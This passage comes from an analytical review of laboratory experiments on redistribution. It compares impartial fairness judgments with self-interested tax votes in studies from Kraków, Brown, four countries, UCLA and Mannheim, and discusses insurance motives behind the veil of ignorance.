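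*Leaky bucket in the lab* (Tepe, Lutz and colleagues, 2017) describes a better comparison for Kraków, an experiment by Beckman and co-authors in the United States and China in which votes determined real payments whether or not participants knew their positions. Groups of five voted between two lists of payments. One list was more equal, but part of the money transferred to make it so was lost. When participants did not know which payment would be theirs, they rejected transfers with a 50% loss in three cases out of four. Once they knew their positions, transfers with a 67% loss passed every time. Because real money was at stake in both conditions, the change is hard to attribute to questionnaire answers that had no consequences. *Risk, Inequality Aversion and Biases Born of Social Position* (Beckman, Formby and colleagues, 2004) also reports that people who knew their positions were "quite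 insensitive to inefficiency".

Tepe and colleagues ran an experiment with the formula Czarnik had used. They put 325 participants in groups of five, randomly assigned them unequal incomes, and removed 0%, 5%, 20% or 60% of the tax revenue. Participants first stated their preferred tax rate privately. A 5% loss lowered this rate by about 10 percentage points compared with no loss, a 20% loss by 5 points and a 60% loss by 11. People seem to have reacted more to whether money was lost than to how much, at least until they had exchanged proposals with their group. In the final vote, the 60% loss lowered rates by 28 points.

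Czarnik did not test a tax without waste. If the Kraków students reacted in the same way, a fiscal cost of 10% may already have lowered their votes, and comparing 10% with 30% would miss most of the effect. The table of votes therefore shows that low earners tolerated a great deal of waste, but not that waste made no difference to them.

Money also probably does not explain the votes where waste was greatest. Students received the average of 48 rounds, so a game of twelve rounds made up a quarter of their final payment. In a 15–30 pair with a 30% fiscal cost, a low earner who voted for a 100% tax throughout the game, rather than 0%, added about 0.09 PLN to that payment and took about 1.78 PLN from the partner's, whereas decoding one sheet had earned 15 PLN. A selfish student would still take the 0.09 PLN, but it is very little reason to abandon a principle. In a 15–60 pair with a 10% cost,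 the same choice was worth 2.34 PLN to the low earner.

Envy is another possible explanation, which Czarnik mentions alongside self-interest. Some low earners may have wanted to make a richer partner poorer even if they gained almost nothing. Beckman and colleagues similarly found that their participants showed considerable antipathy to other people's gains, whether those people were richer or poorer. Students may also have wanted to punish a partner who gave nothing, or they may not have worked out how little the tax brought them.

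### Each low earner against their own answer

A low earner who cast a high vote was not necessarily breaking their own rule, because they might have thought all along that the high earner deserved less than 60 PLN. Czarnik therefore compared each low earner's decisions with that student's answer to the 105-złoty question.

Czarnik first calculated what the high earner would have finished with if only the low earner's decisions had counted. He treated the high earner as having voted for 0% and given nothing, then added any gift from the low earner. Otherwise, a high earner who voted for some tax or made a gift could finish below the fair amount through their own generosity. He then compared the calculated income with what the low earner had said a person with that number of sheets should receive. If the calculated income was lower, the low earner had violated their own fairness rule.

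Suppose a student who earned 15 PLN endorsed 15–30–60 and then voted for an 80% tax when paired with someone who earned 60 PLN. With the partner's vote set to zero, the tax rate is 40%. At a fiscal cost of 10%, the partner ends up with 49.50 PLN, 10.50 less than the student had called fair.

Czarnik applied the test only where the low earner could respect the partner's fair pay without giving up any of their own. The pair's total earnings had to cover what the low earner considered fair for both of them, and the high earner's fair pay could not exceed what the high earner had actually earned. Of the 35 games that students played first in their series of four, 29 met these conditions, and the low earner violated their own rule in 23 of those 29 (79%).

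A violation could be tiny. For a student who had endorsed piecework pay, any tax vote above zero broke the rule unless a gift offset it. A vote of 1% in a 15–60 pair with a 10% fiscal cost takes 0.13 PLN from the high earner. Czarnik reports no margin of tolerance, so this vote would count the same as a vote for 100%.

The test was much easier to pass for students who had wanted more equal pay. In a 15–60 pair with a fiscal cost of 10%, a low earner who had proposed 20–35–50 could vote for a tax of up to 76% and pass, because the partner would still have the proposed 50 PLN. In a 30–60 pair with the same cost, the student could vote for 100% and pass, because the high earner would still have 50.25 PLN, so a completely selfish vote would count as keeping to the rule. In a 15–30 pair, the same student would be dropped from the test, because 20 and 35 add up to more than the 45 PLN the pair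 had earned.

So the 79% combines students who took almost nothing with students who took as much as they could, and some of the six who passed may have been selfish too. The larger shortfalls are better evidence of selfishness. In the 15–60 pairs, most low earners pushed the high earner more than 10 PLN below the income the low earners themselves had called fair. A low earner could take at most 13.13 PLN at the lower fiscal cost and 16.88 PLN at the higher one. To take more than 10 PLN without sending anything back, they had to vote for a tax rate above 76% at the lower cost or 59% at the higher one. Those votes are too high to be explained by rounding or a slight change of mind about what four sheets are worth.

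The numbers are small, however. There were at most twelve first games between students who had earned 15 and 60 PLN, so "most" could mean seven people. If the 29 testable games were a random sample, the true violation rate could plausibly be between about 60% and 90%. Even at 60%, most low earners did not keep to what they had said, at least in this kind of game.

### The effect of earlier partners

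Half of the students who had earned 15 PLN began with a partner who had earned 30 and then moved to one who had earned 60. The other half met the richer partner first. With their first partners, these students voted for higher taxes when the income gap was larger. After they changed partners, the pattern reversed. Students who moved from a 60-PLN partner to a 30-PLN partner voted for high taxes, while those who moved the other way voted for lower ones.

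Czarnik attributes this to inertia. Students who first met a partner with four times their income learned that voting for high taxes earned them more, and any reluctance to exploit a richer partner weakened. They kept voting for high taxes when the gap narrowed. Students who began with a smaller gap had less to gain from the tax and perhaps less sense that it was justified, so they learned restraint and kept to it in the later games. He acknowledges that he thought of this explanation after seeing the results.

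The partners' experience in earlier games may also have contributed. In the later 15–30 games, the student with 30 PLN had just spent two games as the poorer member of a 30–60 pair. In the later 15–60 games, the student with 60 PLN had just played two games against someone with 30 PLN, where gifts had been largest. If these high earners carried over habits from those games, the low earners may have been responding to their new partners and not only repeating what they had done before.

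Either way, the history effect makes votes harder to predict from fairness judgments, because the votes depended heavily on whom the student had met first, which has nothing to do with how much work anyone did. The violation test avoids this problem because Czarnik used only the first game in each series.

He also suggests, while calling this risky, that real societies may behave similarly. Voters might stick to moderate redistribution for a while as inequality grows, and keep demanding high redistribution after inequality falls. Twelve-round games between pairs of students offer little support for this. The low earners had a fixed position and half the voting power, and nobody had to earn the next round's income.

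### Selfishness or retaliation

The first games still had twelve rounds, so students had time to react to each other. A low earner who saw a partner vote for 0% and give nothing could not tell whether the partner was greedy or sincerely believed that everyone should keep what they had earned. High earners who saw a vote for 80% also could not be sure whether the low earner was grabbing money or reacting to what looked like meanness.

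Czarnik (2016), in *Reading minds of experimental subjects*, used questionnaires from before and after a redistribution game to study how players interpreted each other's decisions. Players mostly thought their partners had bad intentions. They described their own decisions as rational self-interest, as reciprocating how their partners had treated them, or as an attempt to avoid waste. Czarnik suggests that this suspicion may be an important reason why players who could not communicate failed to establish lasting cooperation, even when both understood what they would gain from it and how to achieve it.

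This makes some of the Kraków violations look less like self-interest simply overriding fairness judgments. Suppose a low earner intends to respect piecework pay but also expects a partner with four times the income to share a little. The partner gives nothing, so the low earner starts voting for tax. The partner sees this as exploitation and decides never to give. Each could honestly claim to be only responding to the other, but the test would still record a violation.

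These accounts may not be fully reliable, because players who explain their motives after a game may prefer to say "reciprocity" than "greed". But many admitted to self-interest, so they were not just flattering themselves. First-round votes would help to separate the motives, since the new partner had not yet done anything to retaliate against, but Czarnik reports only averages over whole games.

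He also found some evidence that players made friendlier decisions if they understood the benefits of mutual tit-for-tat, a strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the partner's previous move. A friendly vote may therefore reflect an understanding of strategy as much as fairness. A low earner who votes for a lower tax in the hope of a gift is still pursuing money, and a high earner who makes the gift may be trying to protect their income from the tax.

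Czarnik attributes the difference between answers and votes to self-interest, but the 105-złoty question also differed from the votes in that it involved no partner to reward or punish and no waste. He could have isolated the effect of having a stake by asking the same students, as paid spectators, to set the tax rate for another pair under the same fiscal costs. If they had chosen rates near zero for strangers and 75% for themselves, his explanation would be much harder to dispute.

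The experiment also doesn't show whether students who gave more egalitarian fairness answers voted for higher taxes than other students did. Low earners who had proposed slightly more equal divisions may also have voted for higher taxes than the other low earners, even if almost everyone voted for more than their own rule allowed. Czarnik does not report how the proportionality index relates to individual votes. Most students gave the same answer, and each kind of pair included only about a dozen low earners, so his data would have been poorly suited to detecting such a relationship.

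## How much one person's impartial choice predicts

*Preferences for Redistribution and Perception of Fairness* (Durante, Putterman and van der Weele, 2013) came close to the comparison that the Kraków game lacked. In this experiment at Brown University, the same people set taxes for strangers and then for a group that included themselves. Both choices involved real money and the same waste, and nobody had a partner to reward or punish. Participants disagreed enough about taxes for the researchers to check whether those who wanted more redistribution among strangers also chose more of it for their own group.

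### Three choices about the same incomes

Each of the sixteen sessions had 21 undergraduates. Twenty would receive incomes ranging from $0.11 to $100, in the same proportions as pre-tax incomes in the United States. The average was $19.80, but the single income of $100 raised it so much that only seven of the twenty incomes exceeded it. Participants set a tax rate between 0% and 100%, in steps of ten, and everyone received an equal share of the revenue. If no money was lost, a 50% tax would cut the third-highest income from $36.55 to about $28 and raise the fifteenth from $6.81 to about $13.

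Incomes could depend on a random draw, the average income of the area where a participant's family had lived during high school, a general knowledge quiz, or Tetris. Participants chose a separate tax rate for each method. At the end, one method and one participant were picked at random, and that participant's rate for that method applied to the group. Participants therefore had no reason to bargain or to guess what others would do.

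Participants first chose a tax rate as spectators. The person whose rate took effect would receive between $19.80 and $21.80 however the others' money was divided. In twelve of the sessions, though, this person had to pay 25 cents, 50 cents or $1 for every ten points of tax. In half of the sessions, 12.5% or 25% of the tax revenue was lost.

The participants next chose four more rates as veiled choosers, knowing that their own incomes would now come from the same list. They then took the quiz and played Tetris. In seven sessions, a coin toss led to a third stage that nobody had expected. The 147 people in these sessions learned their rank under each method and could revise their rates as stakeholders.

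The table gives the average rates. Those in the last two columns follow from the distributions of choices that Durante and colleagues published.

| Source of income | Spectators | Veiled choosers | Stakeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 49% | 55% | 53% |
| Income of home area | 45% | 45% | 53% |
| Tetris | 38% | 37% | 56% |
| Quiz | 37% | 40% | 52% |

Spectators taxed incomes from the random draw about 12 percentage points more than incomes from the quiz or Tetris. Men accounted for most of this difference. They set rates of 47.5% for the random draw and about 29% for the two earned incomes, while women set about 52% and 47%.

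When redistribution cost the spectators money, they still chose a tax in three cases out of four, and they gave up $2.25 on average, about a tenth of their expected pay. They set tax rates of about 45% when ten points of tax cost them nothing, 25 cents or 50 cents, but 34% when ten points cost $1. They set similar rates whether none or 12.5% of the revenue was lost, but lower rates when 25% was lost.

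When participants had a stake but did not yet know their ranks, they raised their rates for the random draw by about five points, which is consistent with wanting to insure against a low income. Under the other three methods, people could guess how they would do. Those who expected to finish first or second chose an average rate of 3.3%, while those who expected to finish in the bottom three chose 76.4%. On average, participants overestimated their rank by one and a half places, which helps explain why rates for the non-random methods rose by about 13 points once people knew their ranks. When Durante and colleagues accounted for expected and actual rank, the rise shrank to 4.5 points and was no longer statistically significant.

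Once they knew their ranks, people in the top ten positions chose an average tax of 20.7%, and the rest chose 83.1%. The difference in chosen tax between earned and unearned incomes, which had been clear among spectators, disappeared.

For the random draw, spectators chose an average tax rate of 49% and stakeholders 53%. These averages are close, but they don't show that impartial judgments predicted the outcome well, because pure selfishness would have produced almost the same stakeholder average. After allowing for the price of taxing and the lost revenue, a 100% tax gave stakeholders the highest income in 318 of their 588 choices. If everyone had maximised their own income, the average rate across all four methods would have been 54%, and it was 53%. The average mostly reflects how many people stood to gain from the tax, so with a different list of incomes, the same degree of selfishness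 could have produced an average of 30% or 70%.

### A reliable relation that predicts little

Durante and colleagues then tested whether people's choices as spectators predicted differences in the tax rates that stakeholders in similar positions chose. They estimated each stakeholder's rate from what the tax would cost or bring that person, the source of the income, personal characteristics such as gender and politics, and the rate the same person had set as a spectator for the same source of income. With the other factors held constant, a spectator rate ten points higher went with a stakeholder rate about 3.4 points higher (coefficient 0.344, standard error 0.070). Allowing for sampling error, the plausible range is roughly two to five points.

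If everyone had kept to the rate they set for strangers, rank would have made no difference and the coefficient would have been 1, whereas a coefficient of 0 would have meant that the spectator choice predicted nothing. The actual coefficient was about a third. Imprecise measurement may have lowered it somewhat, since a person who says 40% one day might say 50% the next, but it cannot explain a gap of 62 points between the two halves of the income ranking.

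Knowing a person's impartial choice improved the prediction only slightly, as measured by pseudo-R², which rose from 0.242 to 0.267 when the spectator rate was added to the model. Pseudo-R² measures how much better a model fits the choices than one that makes the same prediction for everybody. It is 0 if there is no improvement and approaches 1 as the fit becomes perfect, but it is not the share of variation explained.

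The Brown data leave little doubt that people who had been more egalitarian as spectators tended to choose higher taxes as stakeholders, but this relation is of little use for predicting what one person will choose. If one person set 20% as a spectator and another in the same position set 70%, their estimated stakeholder rates differ by only about 17 points. Stakeholders chose exactly 0% or 100% in three-quarters of cases, so a predicted difference of 17 points barely helps in guessing which of the two a given person will pick.

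The spectator rate improved the model's fit more than the other information about each person combined. A model that used only the financial consequences of the tax and the rate of loss had a pseudo-R² of 0.233. Adding gender, ethnicity, politics, home-area income, attitude to risk, economics courses and the source of the income raised it by 0.009, and adding the spectator rate raised it by a further 0.025. Most of the personal characteristics had also lost their influence when people chose as stakeholders. Women set rates about 11 points higher than comparable men as spectators but only 1.5 points higher as stakeholders, and the latter difference could easily be due to chance.

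Of the three kinds of prediction, the Brown results give some support for ranking people, as long as the people compared have the same financial interest. They give no support for predicting that people will keep their own rule. That prediction also failed in Kraków, where 79% of the low earners who could be tested broke their own rule.

Among people who would have maximized their own income by choosing no tax, 31.5% chose a tax anyway. The more money they gave up, the stronger the evidence that they were committed to equality. If taxing had no price and lost no revenue, equal pay would take $80.20 from the person in first place but only 82 cents from the person in seventh, so a generous choice by the person in seventh is much weaker evidence of that commitment.

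Durante and colleagues also estimated a single set of preferences from all the choices combined. About 81% of the weight fell on a person's own expected income, 15% on how risky that income was, 3% on the lowest income in the group and 1% on the group's total income. With these weights, an average participant would pay about 8 cents to narrow the gap between the lowest and the average income by 10%. But in the sessions where redistribution had a price, spectators gave up $2.25 to reduce inequality by 41%, or about 54 cents for each 10%. People appear to have valued equality among strangers far more than the combined estimate suggests, which is low because it includes decisions that affected their own incomes.

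### The order of the choices

Every participant at Brown chose as a spectator first. Durante and colleagues wanted people to consider the division among others before thinking about a personal stake, but the researchers acknowledge that the order may have affected the results. Someone who had just set a 60% tax for strangers might have stayed near 60% to seem consistent, which would make the spectator choice look more predictive than it is. Someone else might have felt that they had already shown their generosity and could now look after themselves. This effect, which psychologists call moral licensing, would make the gap between the two choices look too large.

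The order is less likely to distort the effect of rank than the coefficient of 0.344. In the random draw, chance alone decided who was rich, so the rich and the poor had gone through the same sequence and should have felt the same pressures on average. The coefficient, however, depends entirely on comparing an earlier answer with a later one from the same person. The economist David Bjerk's design avoids this problem.

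### The same comparison in four countries

*Why do Preferences for Redistribution Differ Across Countries?* (Grimalda, Farina and colleagues, 2022) adapted the Brown experiment for students in the United States, Italy, Germany and Norway. It included 58 sessions of 21 people at seven universities. Incomes ranged from 1 to 21 tokens, with one person at each level, and a token was worth $1.30 in Washington State. No tokens were lost in redistribution, and there was no charge for choosing it. Since the average income was 11 tokens, a selfish person with fewer than 11 would choose a 100% tax and one with more than 11 would choose 0%.

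Each participant faced only one of four sources of income, depending on the session: a fair lottery, a lottery that gave two tickets instead of one to the ten people from the wealthiest areas, a test of abstract reasoning, or a dull search for letters in a jumbled text. The participants made four choices in a fixed order. They first set a tax as spectators, who would receive 11 tokens whatever they chose. They then chose twice as veiled choosers, the second time after learning what incomes they had drawn or earned in the two earlier rounds. Finally, they learned their income for the third round and had an unannounced chance to revise their last choice.

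The median spectator chose a tax of 25% in the United States, 30% in Italy, and 50% in both Germany and Norway. The next table shows how many percentage points each country's rates were above or below the American rates, after Grimalda and colleagues adjusted for participants' backgrounds. An asterisk marks a gap that is statistically significant at the 5% level. The model allows for people who might have chosen a rate below 0% or above 100% if they could, so the gaps between the rates people actually chose are somewhat smaller.

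| Choice | Italy | Germany | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectators | +5 | +16* | +17* |
| Veiled choosers, no information | −2 | +10* | +9* |
| Veiled choosers who knew their earlier incomes | 0 | +4 | +9 |
| All stakeholders | +5 | +17* | +22* |
| Stakeholders with more than 11 tokens | +10 | +3 | +6 |
| Stakeholders with 11 tokens or fewer | −3 | +26* | +33* |

At the country level, the impartial choices predicted the later ones rather well. Germans and Norwegians wanted more redistribution than Americans and Italians when they had nothing to gain, and again when they knew their own incomes. The gaps were smaller behind the veil, because Germans and Norwegians lowered their rates by about 5 and 8 points when they moved from spectator to veiled chooser. Grimalda and colleagues link this to a greater willingness to take risks. Americans and Italians were more overconfident about how much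 they would earn, which by itself would have widened the gaps.

Among stakeholders, high earners chose similar rates in every country, with medians from 5% in the United States to 15% in Norway. Almost all of the difference between countries came from low earners, whose median ranged from 50% in the United States to 100% in Norway. As spectators, Norwegians had called for more redistribution than Americans, but high-earning Norwegians who had to pay for it were hardly more generous than high-earning Americans.

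The Norwegian low earners' choices are difficult to interpret, because a 100% tax was both the most equal outcome and the most profitable one for them. The American low earners' choices are better evidence that an impartial view can restrain self-interest. Someone with 1 token who chose a 50% tax instead of 100% would finish with 6 tokens rather than 11, a loss worth $6.50 in Washington State. Many American and Italian low earners accepted such a loss, consistent with the lower tax rates their compatriots chose as spectators. The norm of letting people keep their incomes seems to have restrained some of the poor in the United States and Italy, but the norm of equality did much less to make the rich in Germany and Norway give up income.

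Countries also differed in whether people still distinguished merit from luck when they had a stake. As spectators, Americans and Norwegians taxed income from the tasks less than income from the lotteries, but they made almost no distinction when they knew what they would earn. This matches the result at Brown. Germans and Italians made the distinction in all four choices.

Across the four countries, 41.4% of participants chose exactly the tax rate that maximised their own income, compared with 65.8% at Brown. High earners chose an average rate of 22% and those with fewer than 11 tokens chose 65%, a gap of 43 points, compared with 62 at Brown. Grimalda and colleagues suggest that greater inequality at Brown may explain the difference. The poorest person at Brown could raise their income from 11 cents to almost $20, while the poorest person in the four-country study could raise theirs from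 about $1.30 to $14.30.

The spectator rate also predicted individuals' later choices, with a coefficient of 0.86. This coefficient and the 0.344 at Brown measure different things. The 0.86 covers all three later choices, and in two of those people did not yet know their incomes, so they were less sure which rate would benefit them. It also comes from a model of the rate people would have chosen without the limits at 0% and 100%, which makes the coefficient larger. The fixed order of the choices may have raised it too. In the last choice, only 49.5% of participants changed the rate they had set before they knew their income. Some of the others may already have had the rate they wanted, but some may just have left their earlier answer alone.

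All of these participants were students, and their results varied within countries. Across the four choices, students in Washington State wanted 13 points more redistribution than those in Mississippi, which is nearly as large as the gap between American and German spectators. Still, the spectator results agree with those of Almås and colleagues, who sampled the general population and found that Norwegians left 20 points less inequality than Americans on a scale from 0 to 100. The equivalent gap between the students was 16 points.

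### Opinions, votes and donations

Impartial choices also help predict people's views on taxes and welfare outside the laboratory. Harrs and Sterba, who had classified Americans by how they divided money between two workers, asked the same people about policies such as universal health care and more generous unemployment benefits during the coronavirus pandemic. Egalitarians' support for redistribution was 0.88 standard deviations higher than libertarians'. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average egalitarian was more supportive than about four-fifths of the libertarians. The gap was still 0.53 standard deviations after the researchers accounted for people's backgrounds, incomes and beliefs about why some people are richer than others. By comparison, the highest and lowest income brackets differed by 0.46.

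Meritocrats who thought that inequality in the United States was mainly due to luck supported redistribution as much as egalitarians did, while those who put it down to merit opposed redistribution at least as strongly as libertarians did. To predict a meritocrat's view of a tax, one therefore has to know what they think causes inequality as well as what they consider fair. Harrs and Sterba found the same patterns among 10,366 people in Sweden, Norway, Germany, Czechia and Belgium, although their questions about dividing money were hypothetical.

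The results seem to contradict those from Brown, where financial interest overwhelmed the impartial choice, but the stakes were different. People neither gain nor lose money by answering a survey about health care, and most can only guess how a reform would affect their income. At Brown, people knew exactly how much they would receive under each tax rate, and their own choice had a one in 21 chance of taking effect. The survey may show that fairness views shape political opinions when personal gains are remote or unclear, without showing that people would still act on those views if offered an exact sum immediately. Harrs and Sterba did find that fairness mattered about as much to people with low incomes as to people with high ones, so concern for fairness does not appear to be limited to the rich.

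The German Internet Panel experiment supports a similar conclusion. People divided money that the recipients had not earned, choosing among options that each followed a different principle, such as equal amounts, the highest total or the highest minimum. Those who chose equality were more likely to support government action to reduce inequality, and the choices also helped predict how people voted and their views on tax rates. These relations persisted after the researchers accounted for a range of personal characteristics.

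In the same experiment, people who had chosen equality between strangers were also more likely than any other group to donate their own money to charity. Donating costs money, so it is a harder test than an opinion about taxes. But donors can give just a few euros, whereas a high earner who accepts an equal division in a redistribution game may lose most of what they have, so someone could donate regularly and still vote for a 0% tax.

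### One person, several impartial views

Prediction also requires a person's impartial view to be reasonably stable across situations. Bortolotti, Kölle and colleagues (2025), in *Social Risk, Fairness Types, and Redistribution*, found that this view can depend heavily on how an inequality arose. American workers recruited online first chose between a safe 100 tokens and a gamble that paid either 300 or nothing. Then 353 students in Cologne, who received a fixed 10 euros, divided the combined earnings of pairs of these workers as spectators.

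The gamble had three versions. In one, a computer draw decided the result. In another, the draw also decided how much a third person received, and that person always did better if the worker took the gamble. In the last, the third person chose whether to split 600 tokens equally with the worker or keep them all, so a worker who took the gamble was trusting a stranger.

Before redistribution, the Gini coefficient in the unequal pairs averaged 0.83 in every version. Spectators reduced it to 0.52 when only a computer draw was involved and to 0.48 when the draw also affected a third person, a difference that could be due to chance. They reduced it to 0.41 when another person had decided the result. Spectators redistributed in 45% of the unequal pairs in the first version, 53% in the second and 60% in the third, but when they did redistribute, they left about the same inequality in all three.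 More spectators seem to have seen a reason to compensate someone let down by another person than someone who had bad luck.

Bortolotti and colleagues then grouped the spectators by their pattern of choices. Besides egalitarians and libertarians, they identified "choice egalitarians", who equalised earnings only between workers who had made the same choice, and "insurers", who compensated anyone whose gamble had failed. Libertarians and choice egalitarians together made up more than 60% of spectators when a computer decided the result, but a minority when a person decided it. In that case, insurers were the largest group, at 32%.

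Each student judged only one version, so the data don't show how any one person's judgment would change between versions. But all the students came from the same pool in Cologne, so those who judged the trust version are unlikely to have held such different principles by chance. Many of the insurers would probably have counted as libertarians or choice egalitarians if they had judged a computer draw instead. A label based on one kind of inequality may therefore fail to predict how a person judges another kind, even when they have nothing at stake in either. The Brown estimate largely avoids this problem because it compares each stakeholder's tax rate with the rate the same person had set as a spectator for the same source of income.

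## Fairness, insurance or framing: what impartial choices measure

At Brown, participants chose higher taxes on randomly assigned incomes when deciding behind a veil, before learning their own income, than when deciding as spectators. They may have wanted to insure themselves against a low income, which makes choices behind a veil hard to interpret. Someone who votes for high taxes before learning their income and for none afterwards may have abandoned a view of fairness, or may only have wanted insurance in the first place.

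### A selfish chooser behind the veil

Suppose Eva has an equal chance of earning 20 or 80 euros, and another person will earn the other amount. A tax takes the same share of both incomes, and the two split the revenue equally. Eva cares only about her own money, and her utility rises with the logarithm of her income. Without a tax, her gamble is worth as much to her as a guaranteed 40 euros, because 40 × 40 = 20 × 80. A 100% tax guarantees her 50 euros, so she votes for it.

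If some of the revenue is lost, this insurance lowers Eva's expected income. With an efficiency loss of 10% and a tax rate of *T*, she ends up with either 20 + 25*T* or 80 − 35*T*. Her expected utility is highest when the product of these two amounts is largest, at a tax rate of 74%. With a 30% loss, the same calculation gives 22%.

| Efficiency loss | Eva's vote before she knows her income | Her vote if she earns 20 | Her vote if she earns 80 |
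|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 74% | 100% | 0% |
| 30% | 22% | 100% | 0% |

Eva has the same preferences throughout. If she votes for a 100% tax behind the veil and for 0% after learning that she has 80 euros, she hasn't broken a principle, because neither vote was based on one. A researcher who mistook her first vote for a fairness judgment would report a complete reversal.

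Insurance can explain choices only by people who will receive one of the shares. If Eva were a spectator, it would give her no reason to prefer one tax rate over another. Insurance therefore cannot explain why spectators' judgments in Kraków and at Brown differed from their later votes. It could still explain much of the difference between veiled choices and later votes.

### Choosing before or after the earnings are known

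*In Front of and Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Bjerk, 2016) used different people on each side of the veil, so nobody's choice as a stakeholder could depend on an earlier veiled choice. In each of six rounds, students at the University of California, Los Angeles, had four minutes to answer questions on a topic such as mathematics or sports trivia. Each correct answer earned between 2 and 17 tokens, at a rate randomly assigned to each person, and each token was worth 10 cents. Everyone proposed a tax, and one randomly chosen proposal took effect, with all the revenue shared equally among everyone in the session and none lost.

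One group of 43 students made their proposals before they knew the topic, their rate of pay or their earnings. Over 85% of their proposals included some redistribution, but fewer than 10% were for complete equality. The average proposed tax was 40% and the median 35%. Another 43 students first saw a ranked list of everyone's earnings with their own highlighted. Almost 70% of their proposals were for either no tax or a 100% tax, mostly whichever left them with more money. Over 70% of the proposals from people with above-average earnings were for no tax, and almost 60% of those from people with below-average earnings were for a 100% tax. Students who chose a tax in between tended to have earnings near the average, so they gave up little money.

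Bjerk then tested whether high earners kept their money because they thought their skill had earned it. Another 35 students received incomes set entirely by chance, and their proposals followed the same pattern as those of the students who had answered questions.

The two main groups differed only in when they made their proposals, and most people who knew their earnings acted selfishly. Bjerk therefore concludes that most of the demand for redistribution behind the veil was a demand for insurance.

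But if these students had only wanted to insure themselves against low earnings, they should have proposed more redistribution than they did. Because no tax revenue was lost, a selfish, risk-averse person with no reason to expect above-average earnings should have proposed a 100% tax, as Eva did. Most students proposed less than 50%. Fear of discouraging work probably doesn't explain the lower rates, because nobody learned which rate would apply until they had answered the questions.

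The proposed tax rates could still reflect a desire for insurance if students were overconfident. Suppose the average income is 90 tokens, but a student expects an equal chance of 60 or 140, which averages 100. If the student's utility rises with the logarithm of income, the best tax rate for that student is 40%. Bjerk found that students who ended up above the average had proposed much the same rates as those who ended up below it. This suggests that they could not foresee their own results, but the rates would also have been similar if nearly everyone had expected to do a little better than average.

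He also asked students how much they would pay for a coin flip that paid either $100 or nothing. If they had proposed taxes as insurance, those willing to pay more should have proposed lower taxes, but he found no such relation. The question was hypothetical and the group was small, so he could have missed a modest relation.

Another gap in the argument is that selfish votes in front of the veil do not prove that people were selfish behind it. Behind the veil, sharing costs nothing on average, but it costs a known high earner money. A mild concern for others could therefore decide a vote behind the veil and still have no visible effect once a person knows that sharing would cost them several dollars.

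Another 40 students learned their earnings, then had five minutes to exchange anonymous written messages before making proposals. The share of proposals for no tax fell from almost 35% to about 15%, while the share for a 50% tax rose from about 5% to over 25%. Proposals for complete equality stayed at just over 30%. Almost all of the change came from high earners, who could not have been insuring themselves because they already knew what they had earned. Bjerk did not keep the messages, so it is unclear whether low earners appealed to fairness or someone suggested 50% as a compromise.

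Bjerk also looked for the insurance motive outside the laboratory. If people support redistribution as insurance, their views should become more extreme as their position in the income ranking becomes more certain, which tends to happen with age. Americans moved up or down the ranking by an average of 19 percentiles between the ages of 23 and 25, but by only 10 between 45 and 47. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, 16% of people aged 60 to 65 expressed the strongest opposition to government efforts to reduce income differences, compared with 7% of those aged 20 to 25. The strongest support was also more common among the older group, at 22% against 17%. This fits the insurance account, but Bjerk did not estimate the effect of age separately for rich and poor, so the figures don't show that the rich turned against redistribution and the poor came to favour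 it.

### The same risk, alone or with another person

Giving people the same risk with and without somebody else to be fair to separates fairness from insurance more directly. Hörisch (2007), who later published as Schildberg-Hörisch, did this with 167 students at the University of Mannheim in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?* A "giver" had 12 points, worth a euro each, and could pass any number of them to a "receiver", but half of the points passed were lost. To make the payments equal, the giver had to pass 8 points, which left each of them with 4.

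Some students knew they were the giver when they decided how many points the giver would pass to the receiver. Veiled choosers made this decision first, and then a random draw made them giver or receiver and another participant took the other role. In the solitary version, students made the same decision and faced the same draw, but nobody took the other role. A selfish person should choose the same number in the veiled and solitary versions, because their own possible payments are identical. Any systematic difference between these two versions must come from concern about what the other person receives.

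All 167 students made the solitary choice. Of these, 131 also chose behind the veil and 36 as known givers. The table shows the average number of points, out of 12, that they kept for the giver.

| | Known giver | Veiled, with another person | Same risk alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.39 | 8.52 | 8.93 |
| Men | 11.24 | 9.19 | 9.28 |
| Women | 9.63 | 7.00 | 8.31 |

Veiled choosers passed about 3.5 points on average, while students who faced the risk alone passed about 3.1, even though passing points reduced their expected payment. Most of the apparent generosity behind the veil therefore also appeared when no one else could benefit. The difference of 0.4 points could easily be due to chance.

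Men chose almost the same average amount in both versions. Women passed 1.3 points more when another person was involved, a statistically significant difference, but only 40 women chose behind the veil. Behind the veil, 25% of women and 9% of men chose equal payments, as Rawls's maximin rule requires. Very few students of either sex chose equal payments when no one else was involved.

The averages don't show that students' choices changed in both directions. With another person involved, 35% of students passed more than they had alone, 21% passed less and 44% passed the same amount. Some of those who passed less may have wanted to avoid waste, since every point they passed reduced the pair's total by half a point. Others may have answered inconsistently. Nobody made the solitary choice twice, so the data don't show how much people's answers would have varied if they had repeated the same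 choice.

Feldman and López Vargas (2023), in *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences*, found a larger effect of other people's payments. They kept each participant's own risk the same but varied what happened to a partner. In one version, the partner always received the same amount as the participant. In another, a good result for one was a bad result for the other. Participants chose the completely safe option more than 50% more often in the second version than in the first, and this extra caution must have come from a dislike of ending up unequal.

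Behind a two-person veil, one person gets the bad position whenever the other gets the good one, so some of what looks like insurance in these choices may be a dislike of inequality. The amount varies by experiment and was evidently small for most of the men in Mannheim.

### Predicting a veiled choice without a veil

If choices behind the veil combine attitudes to risk with attitudes to other people, we may be able to deduce them by measuring each attitude separately. Kariv and Zame (2008), in *Piercing the Veil of Ignorance*, proved that we can under certain assumptions. They replace every division with its "selfish equivalent", the sum that the chooser would find equally good if everyone else received nothing. A choice behind the veil then becomes an ordinary choice between gambles over the chooser's own money.

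Suppose Felix values a division at his own income plus half of the lower of the two incomes. If he has 80 euros and the other person has 20, he values the division at 80 + 10 = 90. If he has the 20, he values it at 20 + 10 = 30, and if both have 50, at 50 + 25 = 75. Behind the veil, the unequal division gives him an equal chance of 90 or 30, which averages 60. Felix therefore prefers the equal division even if he is indifferent to risk.

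Once Felix knows that he has 80 euros, he prefers keeping them (90) to sharing equally (75), so he votes for no tax. If he has 20, he votes for a 100% tax. With no efficiency loss, Eva votes the same way as Felix both before and after she learns her income, so Bjerk's comparison could not distinguish them. Hörisch's solitary version could, because Eva would still give up some expected income for safety when alone, while Felix would not.

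Kariv and Zame need three assumptions:

- The chooser regards no division as worse than everyone receiving nothing.
- For every division, there is some sum that the chooser would find at least as good if they received it and everyone else received nothing.
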